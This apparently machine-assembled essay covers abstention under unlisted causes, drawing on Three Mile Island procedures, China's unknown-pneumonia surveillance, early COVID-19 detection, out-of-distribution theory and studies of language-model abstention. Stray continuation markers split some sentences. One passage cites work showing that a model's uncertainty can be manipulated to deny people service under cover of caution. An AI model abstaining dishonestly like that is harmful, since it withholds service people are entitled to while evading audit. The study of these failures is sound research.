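### When treating the symptom hides the cause

Relieving a symptom can destroy evidence. An antibiotic can make a throat culture negative, and restarting a frozen server erases the memory that might have shown why it froze. If the delay is short, it is better to take the swab or copy the memory first. When doctors suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they try to draw blood for a culture before starting antibiotics, but they don't wait for the result.

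The fault may also continue unnoticed. If a program gradually uses up a server's memory, restarting the server every night keeps it working but leaves the error in place. Software agents that repair systems can also leave a fault in place if they misdiagnose it. One safeguard is to record each restart and treat the need for another as a new finding. A second is to set a date when someone must look for the cause, even if the symptom is under control.

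### Nuclear procedures after Three Mile Island

In 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. An indicator light led the operators to believe the valve had closed. They had learned to expect a leak to lower both the pressure and the water level, but the pressure fell while the level reading rose. They concluded there was too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

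Emergency procedures at the time were event-oriented. Operators diagnosed the event, such as a leak or a loss of power, and then followed the procedure for it. If they misdiagnosed the event, they followed the wrong procedure, and an event nobody had anticipated had no procedure. In NUREG-0737 (1980), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told plant owners to reanalyse accidents and improve their procedures, and NUREG-0899 (1982) gave guidelines for writing them.

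The newer procedures direct operators to check that the nuclear reaction has stopped, that enough water is cooling the core, that the heat has somewhere to go and that the containment building is intact. If one of these safety functions is failing, they restore it whatever the cause. At Three Mile Island, the cooling water was too hot for its pressure and had begun to boil. Under a function-based rule, that would have been reason enough to add water, even though nobody had found the open valve.

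A list of safety functions can be much closer to complete than a list of accidents. Many combinations of failures can damage a core, but it overheats only when the fuel produces heat faster than the coolant removes it. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the procedures for boiling-water reactors, a common type, cover accidents that don't appear in a risk analysis, as well as sequences of events that such analyses rate as very improbable.

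Operators who focus on restoring functions still need a diagnosis. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report on the new procedures, concludes that they could be effective in theory but raises the concern that different accidents can share symptoms. For example, a broken pipe inside the containment building and a burst tube in a steam generator both lower the pressure of the cooling water. Adding water helps in both cases, but with a burst tube the operators must also isolate the damaged generator, or radioactive water will keep leaking into the steam system. The procedures also rely on instruments, so a misleading reading can make a failing function look healthy.

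The Point Lepreau plant in Canada combined the two approaches. *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*, by Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues, describes one track for events that operators recognise and have a specific procedure for, and another for when critical safety measurements go outside their limits. A diagnostic program could similarly recommend a specific treatment when a listed cause is well supported, and otherwise protect the patient's breathing, circulation and fluid balance.

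### A reporting category for unknown pneumonia

China's health authorities created a category for unlisted causes after the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe lung infection from a coronavirus that was new at the time. The category is "pneumonia of unknown etiology", or unknown cause. Xiang, Havers and colleagues (2013), in *Use of National Pneumonia Surveillance to Describe Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Epidemiology, China*, set out the rules that applied from 2004 to March 2013. Hospitals and clinics had to report any patient who had no clear diagnosis and met four criteria:

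- a fever above 38°C, measured in the armpit
- an X-ray or scan consistent with pneumonia
- a normal or low white blood cell count, or a low count of one type, lymphocytes, early in the illness
- no clear improvement, or worsening, after three to five days of standard antimicrobial treatment

None of the criteria names a disease. Meeting the last two makes ordinary bacterial pneumonia less likely, because it usually raises the white cell count and responds to antibiotics.

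The system collected reports of patients whose illness no known disease seemed to explain, but the tests that followed were much narrower and mostly covered known diseases. Laboratories had to test for SARS and H5N1 bird flu, and from October 2012 also for MERS, another coronavirus disease. Expert committees at three levels of government then decided whether the patient had SARS or H5N1. If they decided the patient had neither, and there was no other diagnosis, officials recorded "disease of other unknown cause" and investigated no further.

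Clusters were an exception. *Unknown Disease Outbreaks Detection* gives the 2007 definition of a cluster as two or more linked cases within two weeks. If the provincial committee couldn't diagnose the patients in a cluster, the province sent specimens to the national Center for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

In a little over nine years, the system received 1,016 reports. Of the 976 with a recorded outcome, 744 (76%) never received a clear diagnosis. The reports included 39 of the 43 people in mainland China with confirmed H5N1, a disease the system tested for. But most eligible patients were never reported. Xiang and colleagues cite a study of six hospitals in which 442 patients met the criteria in a single year.

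In spring 2013 another bird flu, H7N9, began infecting people. The authorities added a test for it, let specimens bypass the expert committees and stopped requiring that antibiotics fail first. Doctors then reported 1,118 patients in five weeks, more than in the previous nine years, and 94 of them had H7N9. Reporting was uneven. Provinces with no H7N9 cases had 57% of the population but sent 10% of the reports. In Jiangsu province 74% of reported patients tested positive, compared with 4% in Shanghai, which suggests that some doctors tested first and reported only the positives.

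Xiang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot*, checked the system again in 2016, after it had returned to its earlier procedures. They reviewed 2,619 admissions for respiratory infections at two hospitals over three months and found 335 patients who met the definition. Doctors had reported none of them to the national system. The most common reason, given in 76% of interviews, was that the doctor didn't know the system existed.

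The audit also found that doctors had failed to record useful evidence. When staff interviewed the patients, 20% mentioned recent contact with animals, but only 6% of medical records noted it. Xiang and colleagues recommend adding such questions to the standard record, which would cost much less than testing everyone.

### December 2019

Doctors raised the first alarm about COVID-19. The trade publication Scrip recounts that on 26 December 2019, a doctor in Wuhan saw unusual patches on the lung scans of a married couple. Their son had no symptoms, but his scan showed similar patches. The next day the hospital reported these three cases and a fourth to the district CDC. According to Scrip, the national system for unknown pneumonia did not report any of the early cases until much later.

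*Early Surveillance and Public Health Emergency Responses* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares these events with the discovery of H7N9 in Shanghai. Day 1 is the day the first patient entered hospital.

| Event | Shanghai, 2013 | Wuhan, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital reports to the local CDC | Day 6 | Day 20 |
| National CDC isolates the new virus | Day 37 | Day 31 |
| Local government starts an emergency response | Day 41 | Day 46 |

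Laboratory work was faster in Wuhan, but the first report and the government's response were slower. The Wuhan count is approximate because Zhang and colleagues assume the first confirmed patient entered hospital on 8 December, while another account dates the first case to 1 December.

Family links between patients raised the alarm in both cities. In Shanghai, one of the early patients was the father or son of another. Single cases of unexplained pneumonia are common, as the 2016 audit showed, but several in one family within days are much harder to attribute to chance. The system's special rule for clusters was therefore sensible, but it could work only if doctors reported the patients.

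*Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics* uses a model to estimate that systematic monitoring in hospitals would have detected the COVID-19 outbreak only roughly three days earlier, after about 2,300 infections instead of 3,400. Worobey's *Dissecting the early COVID-19 cases in Wuhan* (2021) argues that such systems are potentially invaluable but fail unless doctors take part and local authorities share data quickly. It adds that most countries have no such system.

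Isolating patients and protecting staff work against many contagious lung infections, so hospitals could start doing both before anyone had identified the virus. *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, recommends assuming that a new respiratory disease spreads between people until evidence shows otherwise. The panel found that countries with fewer deaths per person had taken precautions earlier, which gave them time to learn more. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the panel chose countries partly for their good or bad outcomes, and the countries differed in many other ways. The argument is also much stronger for masks on a hospital ward than for closing a city, which would do serious harm for no benefit if the disease turned out not to spread between people.

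### Who receives the cases?

When a program abstains, somebody else usually has to decide. Abstaining helps only if that person does enough better than the program on the deferred cases to justify consulting them. Good average performance over all patients doesn't establish this, because the deferred patients are the difficult ones.

Suppose a program defers 100 patients to a specialist, 70 with a listed disease and 30 with an unlisted one. The program would have diagnosed 56 of them correctly. A specialist who learned from the same list diagnoses 63 of the 70 correctly but misdiagnoses the other 30, so deferral prevents 7 errors. If each consultation counts as a tenth of an error, the 100 consultations count as 10 errors, more than deferral prevents. A second specialist is equally good on the listed diseases and also correctly diagnoses half of the patients with unlisted ones. She gets 78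 right, so deferring to her prevents 22 errors with the same number of consultations.

The penalty for abstaining in Chow's rule should therefore include the specialist's own errors. For these patients, it is 0.1 + 0.37 = 0.47 with the first specialist and 0.1 + 0.22 = 0.32 with the second.

One case in the 2016 audit shows how several experts in a row can miss the same thing. The patient had severe lung failure, no diagnosis and no improvement on treatment. His doctor told a supervisor, and the case went through the hospital's expert committee to the local CDC, which tested for influenza. The test was negative, and nobody reported him to the national system, although he met its case definition. Xiang and colleagues don't say what he had, so he may have had a common infection that the test didn't cover.

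In Shanghai in 2013, the local CDC also checked for known causes first. Within hours it had ruled out seven, including seasonal flu, *Legionella* and highly pathogenic bird flu. The hospital then sent the samples to a specialist laboratory, which identified a new bird flu virus more than three weeks later.

In Wuhan, a company sequenced the virus from a 65-year-old deliveryman and told his hospital that he had an unknown coronavirus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A timeline of COVID-19's first weeks in Wuhan* (2021). Broad sequencing reads the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a virus that nobody thought to test for, though it would still miss a poison. A program's designer should likewise send deferred cases to someone with different training or methods, and check that person's accuracy on cases whose true cause was not on the program's list.

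### What refusing costs

Xiang and colleagues estimate that if all Chinese hospitals followed the reporting rules, they would file hundreds of thousands of reports a year, more than laboratories and investigators could handle. Few of the reported patients would have a dangerous new infection. The surge in 2013 strained the system within weeks, and the authorities went back to the old procedures.

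Overload also causes delay. If a program refers 13 patients a day to a reviewer who can see 10, 90 people will be waiting after a month. The patients who most need the reviewer wait along with everyone else, so a program that abstains more often can make their care worse.

Another drawback is needless testing. In the earlier example, the conflict measure would flag about 104 of every 1,000 sore-throat patients, 10 of whom have an unlisted disease. If all 104 had the antibody test, 8 of those 10 would have abnormal results. The other 94 patients, who have a listed disease, would have an extra blood test, and about five of them would get a misleading abnormal result that could lead to more tests.

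People may stop abstaining if it brings them work and no answer. Before 2013, a Chinese doctor who reported an unexplained pneumonia had to help with an investigation, collect specimens, supply information to committees and move the patient to isolation. In return, as Xiang and colleagues point out, the doctor learned only whether the patient had SARS or H5N1.

### When a guess is the better policy

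If a wrong answer is no worse than abstaining, Chow's rule never results in abstaining. This can happen when errors do little harm and can be reversed, and their results are quickly visible.

Suppose a car won't start, and the mechanic's list has three causes: a flat battery (60%), a blown fuse (25%) and an empty tank (15%). Trying the remedy for each takes five minutes and does no harm, while a full inspection takes 30 minutes and always finds the fault. If the list is complete, trying the remedies in order takes 7.75 minutes on average. If 10% of cars have an unlisted fault, the average rises to 11.5 minutes, because those cars need all three attempts and then the inspection. Trying the remedies first remains faster on average than inspecting every car until about 60% of cars have an unlisted fault. After three failed attempts, the mechanic also knows that the fault is probably not on the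 list.

The result of acting on a guess can test the guess only if it depends on whether the guess was right. Most sore throats get better whatever the diagnosis, so a patient's recovery is little evidence that a diagnosis of "a cold" was correct. A clinic that counted every recovery as a correct diagnosis could misdiagnose glandular fever for years.

Antibiotics for pneumonia are a harder case. Doctors often guess that the cause is bacterial, and the patient's response within a few days tests the guess. This test was useful in December 2019, when, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, doctors sent samples to laboratories because patients weren't responding to the usual treatments. A few days on the wrong drug may be tolerable for the patient. But if the disease is contagious, other people may catch it during those days, and changing the drug later doesn't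 help them. The Chinese authorities dropped the requirement for failed treatment from the definition in 2013 to speed up the diagnosis of H7N9, but had restored it by 2016.

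## How can abstention be calibrated for causes nobody has listed?

The corrected abstention rule relies on ε*, the probability that the model doesn't apply to a case, so a clinic that uses the rule needs to know whether ε* is right. Abstention is calibrated for unlisted causes if about 10% of the patients given an ε* of 10% turn out to have an unlisted cause, and likewise at other values.

The check takes many patients. If the clinic fully investigates 100 patients with an ε* of 10%, the share it finds with unlisted causes has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so even 15 such patients would be only weak evidence of a fault.

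Ordinary calibration data can't be used for this check because their labels come from the list. No patient is recorded as having an unlisted cause, so a program that always sets ε* to zero will look best calibrated. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) make the same point about classifiers generally, that training data without unlisted cases carry no information about how common such cases will be.

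Records in which doctors could write any diagnosis are more useful. Suppose 1,000 such records include 12 diagnoses that each appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next patient has a diagnosis new to the records is then 12/1,000, or 1.2%. The estimate treats each patient in turn as the next one and counts how often the diagnosis is missing from the other 999 records, which happens for exactly 12 patients. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) develops this count into a test of whether a new case has a label never seen before.

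### Removing a known cause on purpose

The clinic can also create unlisted causes artificially by hiding known ones from the program. Leave-one-cause-out testing works as follows:

1. Delete one listed cause from the model, along with all its training records, and set the rates and thresholds again without it.
2. Keep patients with that cause in the test set, mixed with patients whose causes are still listed.
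3. Run the program and record its diagnosis, its ε*, whether it abstained and which test it requested.
4. Calculate the false-alarm rate (the share of covered patients it flagged) and the detection rate (the share of patients with the removed cause it flagged).
5. Use the full model to judge the requested test. A test could reveal the gap if the removed cause makes some result much more likely than any remaining cause does.
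6. Restore the cause and repeat with the next one.

Suppose the sore-throat model now lists colds (77.6% of patients), strep throat (19.4%) and glandular fever (3%), with the same invented rates as before. The table compares two alarms. One sounds when the conflict measure is at least as high as it was for the woman with glandular fever, and the other sounds when the surprise index is below 5%.

| Cause removed | Conflict: false alarms | Conflict: detected | Surprise: false alarms | Surprise: detected |
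|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glandular fever | 9.5% | 48% | 3.8% | 52% |
| Strep throat | 0% | 0% | 4.8% | 98% |
| Cold | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 82% |

A designer who removed only glandular fever from the model would conclude that the two alarms detect missing causes about equally well. Removing strep throat would show that they don't. Colds and glandular fever each give a negative result on either throat test 95% of the time, so the two tests are independent in the reduced model. The conflict measure compares this model with one that assumes independence, and two positive tests have a probability of 1 in 400 under both. The measure therefore shows no conflict, even though the result is rare.

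The 98% in the table assumes that every patient has had both throat tests. A program that chose its own tests by expected information gain would order neither, because its two remaining causes predict the same results. The surprise index would then detect 36% of strep patients, from fever and swollen glands alone. Evaluating the index on complete records can therefore greatly overstate what a program would detect when it has to ask for the evidence.

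These figures apply to future unlisted causes only if those causes resemble the removed ones, and they may not. Doctors could list strep throat because they had learned to tell it apart from a cold, while a disease that nobody has identified may be harder to distinguish. The clinic's form also still includes the strep swab after strep throat is deleted from the model, whereas an unknown disease has no test of its own. The detection rates are therefore probably optimistic. A designer can make the evaluation harder by removing the causes that most resemble the remaining ones, or by removing a whole group of related diseases. The lowest detection rate is also a better guide than the average to what the program might miss.

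### The same alarm in two clinics

Detection and false-alarm rates alone don't give ε*. Suppose a detector flags 80% of patients with unlisted causes and 5% of the others, and two clinics each use it on 10,000 patients.

| | 5% have an unlisted cause | 0.5% have an unlisted cause |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, unlisted cause | 400 | 40 |
| Flagged, listed cause | 475 | about 498 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 46% | 7% |

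An alarm should therefore produce an ε* of about 46% in the first clinic and 7% in the second. The abstention rule's limit for the woman with glandular fever was 7.8%, so in the second clinic the program should still diagnose her with a cold after this alarm, even though both clinics use the same detector.

This mistake is easy to make with a leave-one-cause-out test set because its mix of patients is artificial. If half the patients have the removed cause, 94% of the alarms will be right. The designer has to carry over the two rates, 80% and 5%, instead of the 94%. An alarm multiplies the odds of an unlisted cause by 80/5, or 16, and each clinic can apply that factor to its own prior odds.

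To estimate the prior, a clinic can fully investigate a random sample of patients. If it finds no unlisted cause in 300, it can be 95% confident that the share is below about 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. It could also work backward from how often the alarm sounds. If a share $a$ of all patients is flagged, the share with an unlisted cause is

$$\pi = \frac{a - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05}$$

so an alarm rate of 8.75% implies that 5% have an unlisted cause. This costs nothing, but it is fragile. If the true false-alarm rate were 6%, a clinic with no unlisted causes at all would estimate 1.3%.

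### Test sets without the cases that matter

Some evaluations remove the cases for which abstaining is correct. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) describes a deployed system in which a language model reads a case's documents one at a time, and a fixed rule combines its readings to select which of a set of reasons explains the outcome. If no reason gets enough support, the system abstains. Of 1,000 labelled cases, 162 passed the eligibility filter and were split into 129 for calibration and 33 for evaluation. The filter removed every case labelled as having no determinable reason. Wu acknowledges that this makes the benefit of abstaining impossible to measure, gives no curve of errors against the share of cases answered, and makes no quantitative claim about abstention.

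An invented example shows how misleading such a filter can be. Suppose that 20 of 100 cases have no determinable reason, so any answer to them counts as an error. Program A answers every case and gets 64 of the other 80 right. Program B abstains on 18 of the 20 and on 10 of the 80, and it gets 58 of the remaining 70 right. If the 20 cases are filtered out, A has the higher accuracy, with 64 of 80 right against B's 58, and makes only four more errors than B. On all 100 cases, A makes 36 errors and B makes 14.

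Wu also found a calibration problem in rules that compare the total number of votes with a fixed threshold. Suppose a reader names a reason in 90% of documents when it applies and in 20% when it doesn't, and the prior probability that it applies is 20%. If the reader names it in two of three documents, the probability that it applies rises to 39%. If the reader names it in two of six, the probability falls to about 0.1%, because the reader didn't name it in the other four. The rule treats these cases alike because both have two votes. This calculation assumes that the readings are independent given whether the reason applies, and Wu has not tested its predictions on the deployed system.

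Evaluating abstention also requires knowing what the program would have answered when it abstained. The program's owner can log those hidden answers, but an outsider may see only the abstentions. In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas treat the hidden answers as missing data and estimate how well the program would have done if it had not been allowed to abstain. The estimate is possible if the test data are independent of the training data and every kind of case has some chance of getting an answer.

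Suppose a program answers 900 easy cases and gets 855 right. Of 100 hard cases, it answers 10 chosen at random, gets 6 right, and abstains on the rest. Its accuracy on the cases it answered is 94.6%. Scaling the 6 correct answers up to all the hard cases gives 60, so its accuracy without abstention would be about 91.5%. If it always abstained on hard cases, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was cautious or simply bad at them.

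Abstention can also be dishonest. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny people a service while keeping the model's accuracy high. The proposed defence combines calibration audits with cryptographic proof that the operator ran the audited model. A possible unlisted cause would be a convenient excuse for a dishonest refusal, since ordinary records can't rule it out.

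### What records of listed causes cannot teach

Even unlimited data on listed causes may not make a detector reliable for unlisted ones. Researchers study this problem as out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising cases that don't come from the process behind the training data. Fang and colleagues, extending a 2022 conference paper, call it learnable if a single method gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable error as training data accumulate, for every permitted combination of listed and unlisted cases. They prove that it is not learnable in general.

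The simplest reason abstention is hard to calibrate for unlisted causes is that they can produce the same findings as listed ones. Two clinics could have identical records of colds and strep throat, but in one, a new virus that produces no fever, no swollen glands and two negative tests has become more common than colds with those findings. In the other, the virus doesn't exist. The best program would flag these patients in the first clinic and diagnose colds in the second. But a program trained on the records can't distinguish the two clinics, and more records of the same kind won't help.

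A program can fail to learn to detect unlisted causes even when they never produce the same findings as listed ones. Fang and colleagues show that, in this setting, learning succeeds for detectors built from fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The sore-throat form allows 16 combinations, so a program could in principle flag any combination that never appeared in its records. But colds and strep infections can produce all 16, so no combination would identify an unlisted disease.

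Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen one of these negative results and then look for assumptions that avoid it. They note that the standard setup is broadly the same as filtering one label out of the training data, which is what leave-one-cause-out testing does. They prove that a lack of overlap isn't enough when measurements are continuous, even with no limit on how many examples the program collects before stopping. Any finite set of examples has gaps, and unlisted cases might fall in them.

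The program can detect unlisted cases if they are always more than some known distance τ from covered ones. It can then accept everything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unlisted case, and it flags fewer covered cases as examples accumulate. If the covered region also has a known maximum size, a fixed number of examples is enough to guarantee a given accuracy. Detection is also possible without the minimum distance if covered and unlisted cases don't overlap and the probability density of one of the two groups changes smoothly enough.

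Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because their benchmarks have these convenient properties. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection can work for images that differ clearly from the training images in both content and style, and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. The case of the woman with glandular fever meets none of these separation conditions, because real colds can produce exactly her findings.

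### Guarantees from unlabelled patients

Stronger guarantees are possible if the program is given the new patients' findings before it answers, even without their diagnoses. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that works for any distribution of new cases, including cases chosen by an adversary.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, starts by training an ordinary classifier. It then searches for a second rule that agrees with the first on the old cases but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. The old cases can't show which rule is right, so the program abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search on the remaining cases. With enough data, the method guarantees with high probability that

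$$\text{rejection rate on old cases} + \text{error rate on new cases} \le \epsilon$$

where ε here is a chosen tolerance, not the model-failure probability, and an error means answering wrongly instead of abstaining. The tolerance shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ measures how flexible the set of rules is.

The method can detect an unusual group of patients even when each patient looks normal individually. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans from before 2019. A single COVID-19 scan might pass as normal, but a dense cluster of similar scans would be suspicious.

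The share of new cases the program rejects has no fixed limit. It can exceed the share of old cases rejected by up to the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any set of findings. If the program rejects 2% of old cases and the distance is 10%, it may reject up to 12% of new ones. If old and new cases have nothing in common, it may have to reject every new case.

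The guarantee also assumes that the correct rule is among the candidates and stays the same. That is reasonable if the question is whether a scan is abnormal, since "abnormal" is the right answer for a new disease too. The assumption fails if the only possible answers are "cold" and "strep" and the patient has glandular fever. Findings like hers meant a cold in the old records but now mean something else, and Goldwasser and colleagues explicitly exclude this kind of change.

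They also describe a version that uses no labels and looks only for differences between old and new cases. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on both lower-case letters and capitals. The simplest form of this version was highly accurate on the letters it classified, and most of the letters it rejected were capitals. The experiment resembles leave-one-cause-out testing, but it was a fairly easy case because many capitals look different from lower-case letters.

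The algorithm in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) instead accepts or rejects the whole group of new cases. If it accepts, its classifier must have a low error rate on that group with high probability. The algorithm must also accept with high probability if the new cases have the same distribution of findings as the old ones, so it can't meet the first requirement by always rejecting.

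One of their methods compares averages between the old records and the new group, including averages of products of several findings. In the sore-throat example, if 3% of new patients had glandular fever, the share with both fever and swollen glands would rise from 8.0% to 9.2%, and the share with both symptoms and two negative tests would rise from 0.7% to 2.0%. The method rejects the group if these averages differ too much, and otherwise fits its classifier to the old records.

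Klivans and colleagues prove that this can be done efficiently for several kinds of rule, including decision trees and rules that compare a weighted sum of findings with a cutoff. Their proofs assume that the training data follow particular distributions, such as the normal, but assume nothing about the new findings. A missing cause still limits the guarantee. No algorithm of this kind can guarantee an error much below a constant multiple of λ, the smallest total of training error and test error that any candidate rule can achieve. If 5% of new patients have glandular fever and every rule must answer "cold" or "strep", λ is at least 5%.

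### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction instead gives a set of possible answers. To apply it to diagnosis, a designer takes past cases that the program didn't train on and scores how badly the true cause fits each one. For a new patient, the program lists every cause whose score is no worse than a cutoff, which the designer sets so that about 95% of the past cases pass. This list contains the true cause at least 95% of the time, whether or not the causal model is right.

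This guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the past cases and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. An outbreak of an unlisted disease breaks this condition, just as it breaks the guarantee for a threshold set on past cases. Also, no set of listed causes can contain the new disease.

An empty set could be a warning that nothing on the list fits, but only if the score measures how well each cause fits the evidence. If the score were based on the posterior, the set for the woman with glandular fever would contain "a cold", and its small size would be falsely reassuring.

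### How uncertainty estimates fail as conditions change

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets to measure what happens when exchangeability fails. The methods predicted a number, such as the strength of concrete, with an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. Only weighted conformal prediction could abstain instead of giving an interval. It gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one and abstains if too few do.

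They compared three conditions. In the first, the test cases came from the same range as the training cases. In the second, the ranges overlapped, but the test cases were concentrated at one end. In the third, the test cases were of kinds that were rare or absent in training, such as concrete older than any in the training data.

| Test conditions | Intervals containing the truth, 11 methods | Weighted method abstained | Its answered intervals containing the truth |
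|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 81–96% | 5% | 96% |
| Partly different | 81–94% | 22% | 95% |
| Very different | 40–75% | 85% | 88% |

The first two columns of figures are averages over the seven datasets. The final 88% comes from only four, because the weighted method never answered on the other three. On the concrete dataset, it answered 3% of the test cases, and only 67% of the intervals it gave contained the true value. A method that abstains often can therefore still be unreliable on the cases it does answer.

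Some methods failed because their predictions barely changed beyond the training data. Programs based on decision trees learned the heating needs of buildings with windows of limited size, then predicted nearly the same needs for buildings with larger ones. Only 2–4% of their intervals contained the true value. Gaussian processes, which widen their intervals away from known data, did better on average, but their intervals were sometimes very wide. On one dataset, 100% of the intervals contained the true value, but they were twice as wide as the full range of true values.

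The closest experiment to leave-one-cause-out testing involved jet engines. The methods trained on engines with compressor faults, then predicted remaining life for a set of engines that also included fan faults. Weighted conformal prediction abstained on 37% of these cases, and the intervals it did give contained the true remaining life 97% of the time. This result is encouraging, but the task was to predict remaining life, not to name the fault. The method also had no guarantee here, because the new sensor readings overlapped with the old ones and a check based only on inputs can't detect a change in what the same inputs mean.

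Such a problem can last for months. Lawal and colleagues trained the methods on an air-quality sensor's readings from before December and tested them through the winter. In an illustrative run, 69–74% of the Gaussian process's intervals contained the true value in each month from December to March, compared with at least 93% on held-out readings from before December.

Tuning the methods on more of the old data didn't solve this. Improvements on validation data predicted improvements under the first two conditions, but had almost no correlation (0.04) with results under the third. The detector that performs best on ordinary held-out patients may therefore not be the best one for an unlisted disease.

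How a designer splits the records matters even when conditions stay the same. When Lawal and colleagues put readings from the same engine in both the training and calibration data, the conformal intervals became narrower and contained the true value 2 to 6 percentage points less often on new engines. For the same reason, a clinic should keep all of a patient's visits on one side of the split.

Lawal and colleagues conclude that a guarantee that holds beyond the training data must draw on something outside those data, such as physical laws or a few labelled measurements under the new conditions. They found that intervals failed most where prediction errors had grown most, so checking for a rise in errors on the first labelled results is an easy way to spot likely failures. In diagnosis, those results have to come from investigations that can reveal a cause outside the list.

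## Do language models abstain and ask for the right evidence?

A clinic could also give the two-cause model and the woman's findings to a language model. Unlike the sore-throat program, the language model isn't limited to the listed causes. The text it learned from probably includes many descriptions of glandular fever, so it could reply that neither listed cause fits well and suggest an antibody test.

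To abstain and ask for the right evidence reliably, a language model would have to recognise that the evidence doesn't support an answer, decline to give one, ask for a test that could settle the matter and interpret the result correctly. If no familiar explanation fitted, it would also have to look for a different kind of explanation. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, and often on models that newer ones have since surpassed. Only one of the studies below tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which were among the strongest models in autumn 2026, so low scores in the others may understate what current models can do.

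### Recognising a gap and answering anyway

To test whether a model recognizes that the correct answer is missing, researchers can replace that answer in a multiple-choice question with "none of the other answers", as Bedi and colleagues did with medical questions in 2025. But including this catch-all option signals to the model that the list may be incomplete.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, offered no such option. They gave two open models questions that lacked a necessary fact, in subjects including mathematics, history and medical diagnosis. They then used another language model to judge, from the written reasoning behind each answer, whether the model had recognised that something was missing.

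| Model | Condition | Recognised the gap | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | No help | 45.3% | 18.6% |
| | Told to check for missing information | 56.5% | 52.7% |
| | Trained to judge before solving | 88.7% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | No help | 52.9% | 21.1% |
| | Told to check for missing information | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| | Trained to judge before solving | 72.9% | 72.4% |

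Without help, both models recognised about half of the gaps, but abstained on only about 40% of those they recognised. For the rest, they gave an answer that the question didn't support. An instruction to check for missing information removed most of this difference without any training.

Before trying to solve a question, the trained versions had to write whether it could be answered, and stop if they wrote that it could not. They then abstained nearly every time they recognised a gap. The Qwen model still answered more than a quarter of the incomplete questions, because it recognised gaps no better after training than it had with the instruction.

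The training also lowered the Qwen model's share of correct answers on complete questions, from 97.5% to 93.4%. Most of the lost correct answers became abstentions. If these percentages cover every complete question, including the 5.3% that the trained model declined, its share of wrong answers fell from 2.5% to 1.3%. If an abstention counts as a tenth of an error, as in the earlier examples of Chow's rule, the average loss would fall from 0.025 to 0.018, so the trained model would be better even on questions that it could have answered.

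A missing fact leaves several answers possible, so it is more like ambiguity than like an unlisted cause. These results therefore don't show whether either model would recognise a disease that wasn't on its list.

### When the missing evidence is visual

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) found a similar problem in 16 models that interpret images or video. The researchers used a physics simulator to make 1,404 matched pairs of cases. In one case, the video shows enough to answer the question. In the other, a wall hides the crucial event, the video stops before an unpredictable outcome, or the question is impossible to answer, such as one about a ball of a colour that never appears.

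They scored each model with

$$\text{accuracy} \times \max(0,\; A_u - A_a)$$

where accuracy refers to the answerable cases, $A_u$ is the share of unanswerable cases on which the model abstains, and $A_a$ is the share of answerable ones. A model that always abstains scores zero, and so does one that never does.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with an ordinary prompt, at 0.292. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 70% of the answerable cases correctly but abstained on only 10% of the unanswerable ones, for a score of 0.064. With a prompt to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, it abstained on 57% of the unanswerable cases, with no loss of accuracy and few extra abstentions on answerable cases. A version of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with this prompt, at 0.568. The models therefore fail to abstain partly because they treat the task as requiring an answer, which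 would make sense if their training used scoring that rewards guessing.

Models caught impossible questions about four times as often as missing visual evidence. The evidence is mixed on whether they abstain less when nothing in the video looks wrong, as when it stops early, than when a wall blocks the view. In the original round of evaluation, 11 of the 16 models, including all five versions of GPT-5, abstained more often for the wall. Gemma 4 E4B did the opposite, abstaining on 11% of the videos with a wall and, in a later rerun, 60% of those that stopped early.

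Pramono and colleagues then examined the internal activity of three open models to see whether it contained information about answerability even when the models' answers didn't reflect it. They trained a simple classifier on one group of cases and tested it on another. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the classifier ranked a random unanswerable case above a random answerable one 57% to 91% of the time, depending on the groups. It did about as well when the only unanswerable cases were ones where the model had given a confident, unsupported answer. These figures are somewhat inflated because they used the test results to choose the best layer of the network for each comparison.

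Adding the corresponding pattern to the model's internal activity raised its abstentions on answerable videos from 11% to 54% when the prompt allowed "I don't know", but only from 0% to 1% with the ordinary prompt. The extra abstentions were mistakes because the videos were answerable. The experiment therefore shows that the pattern affects abstention, but doesn't offer a way to improve it.

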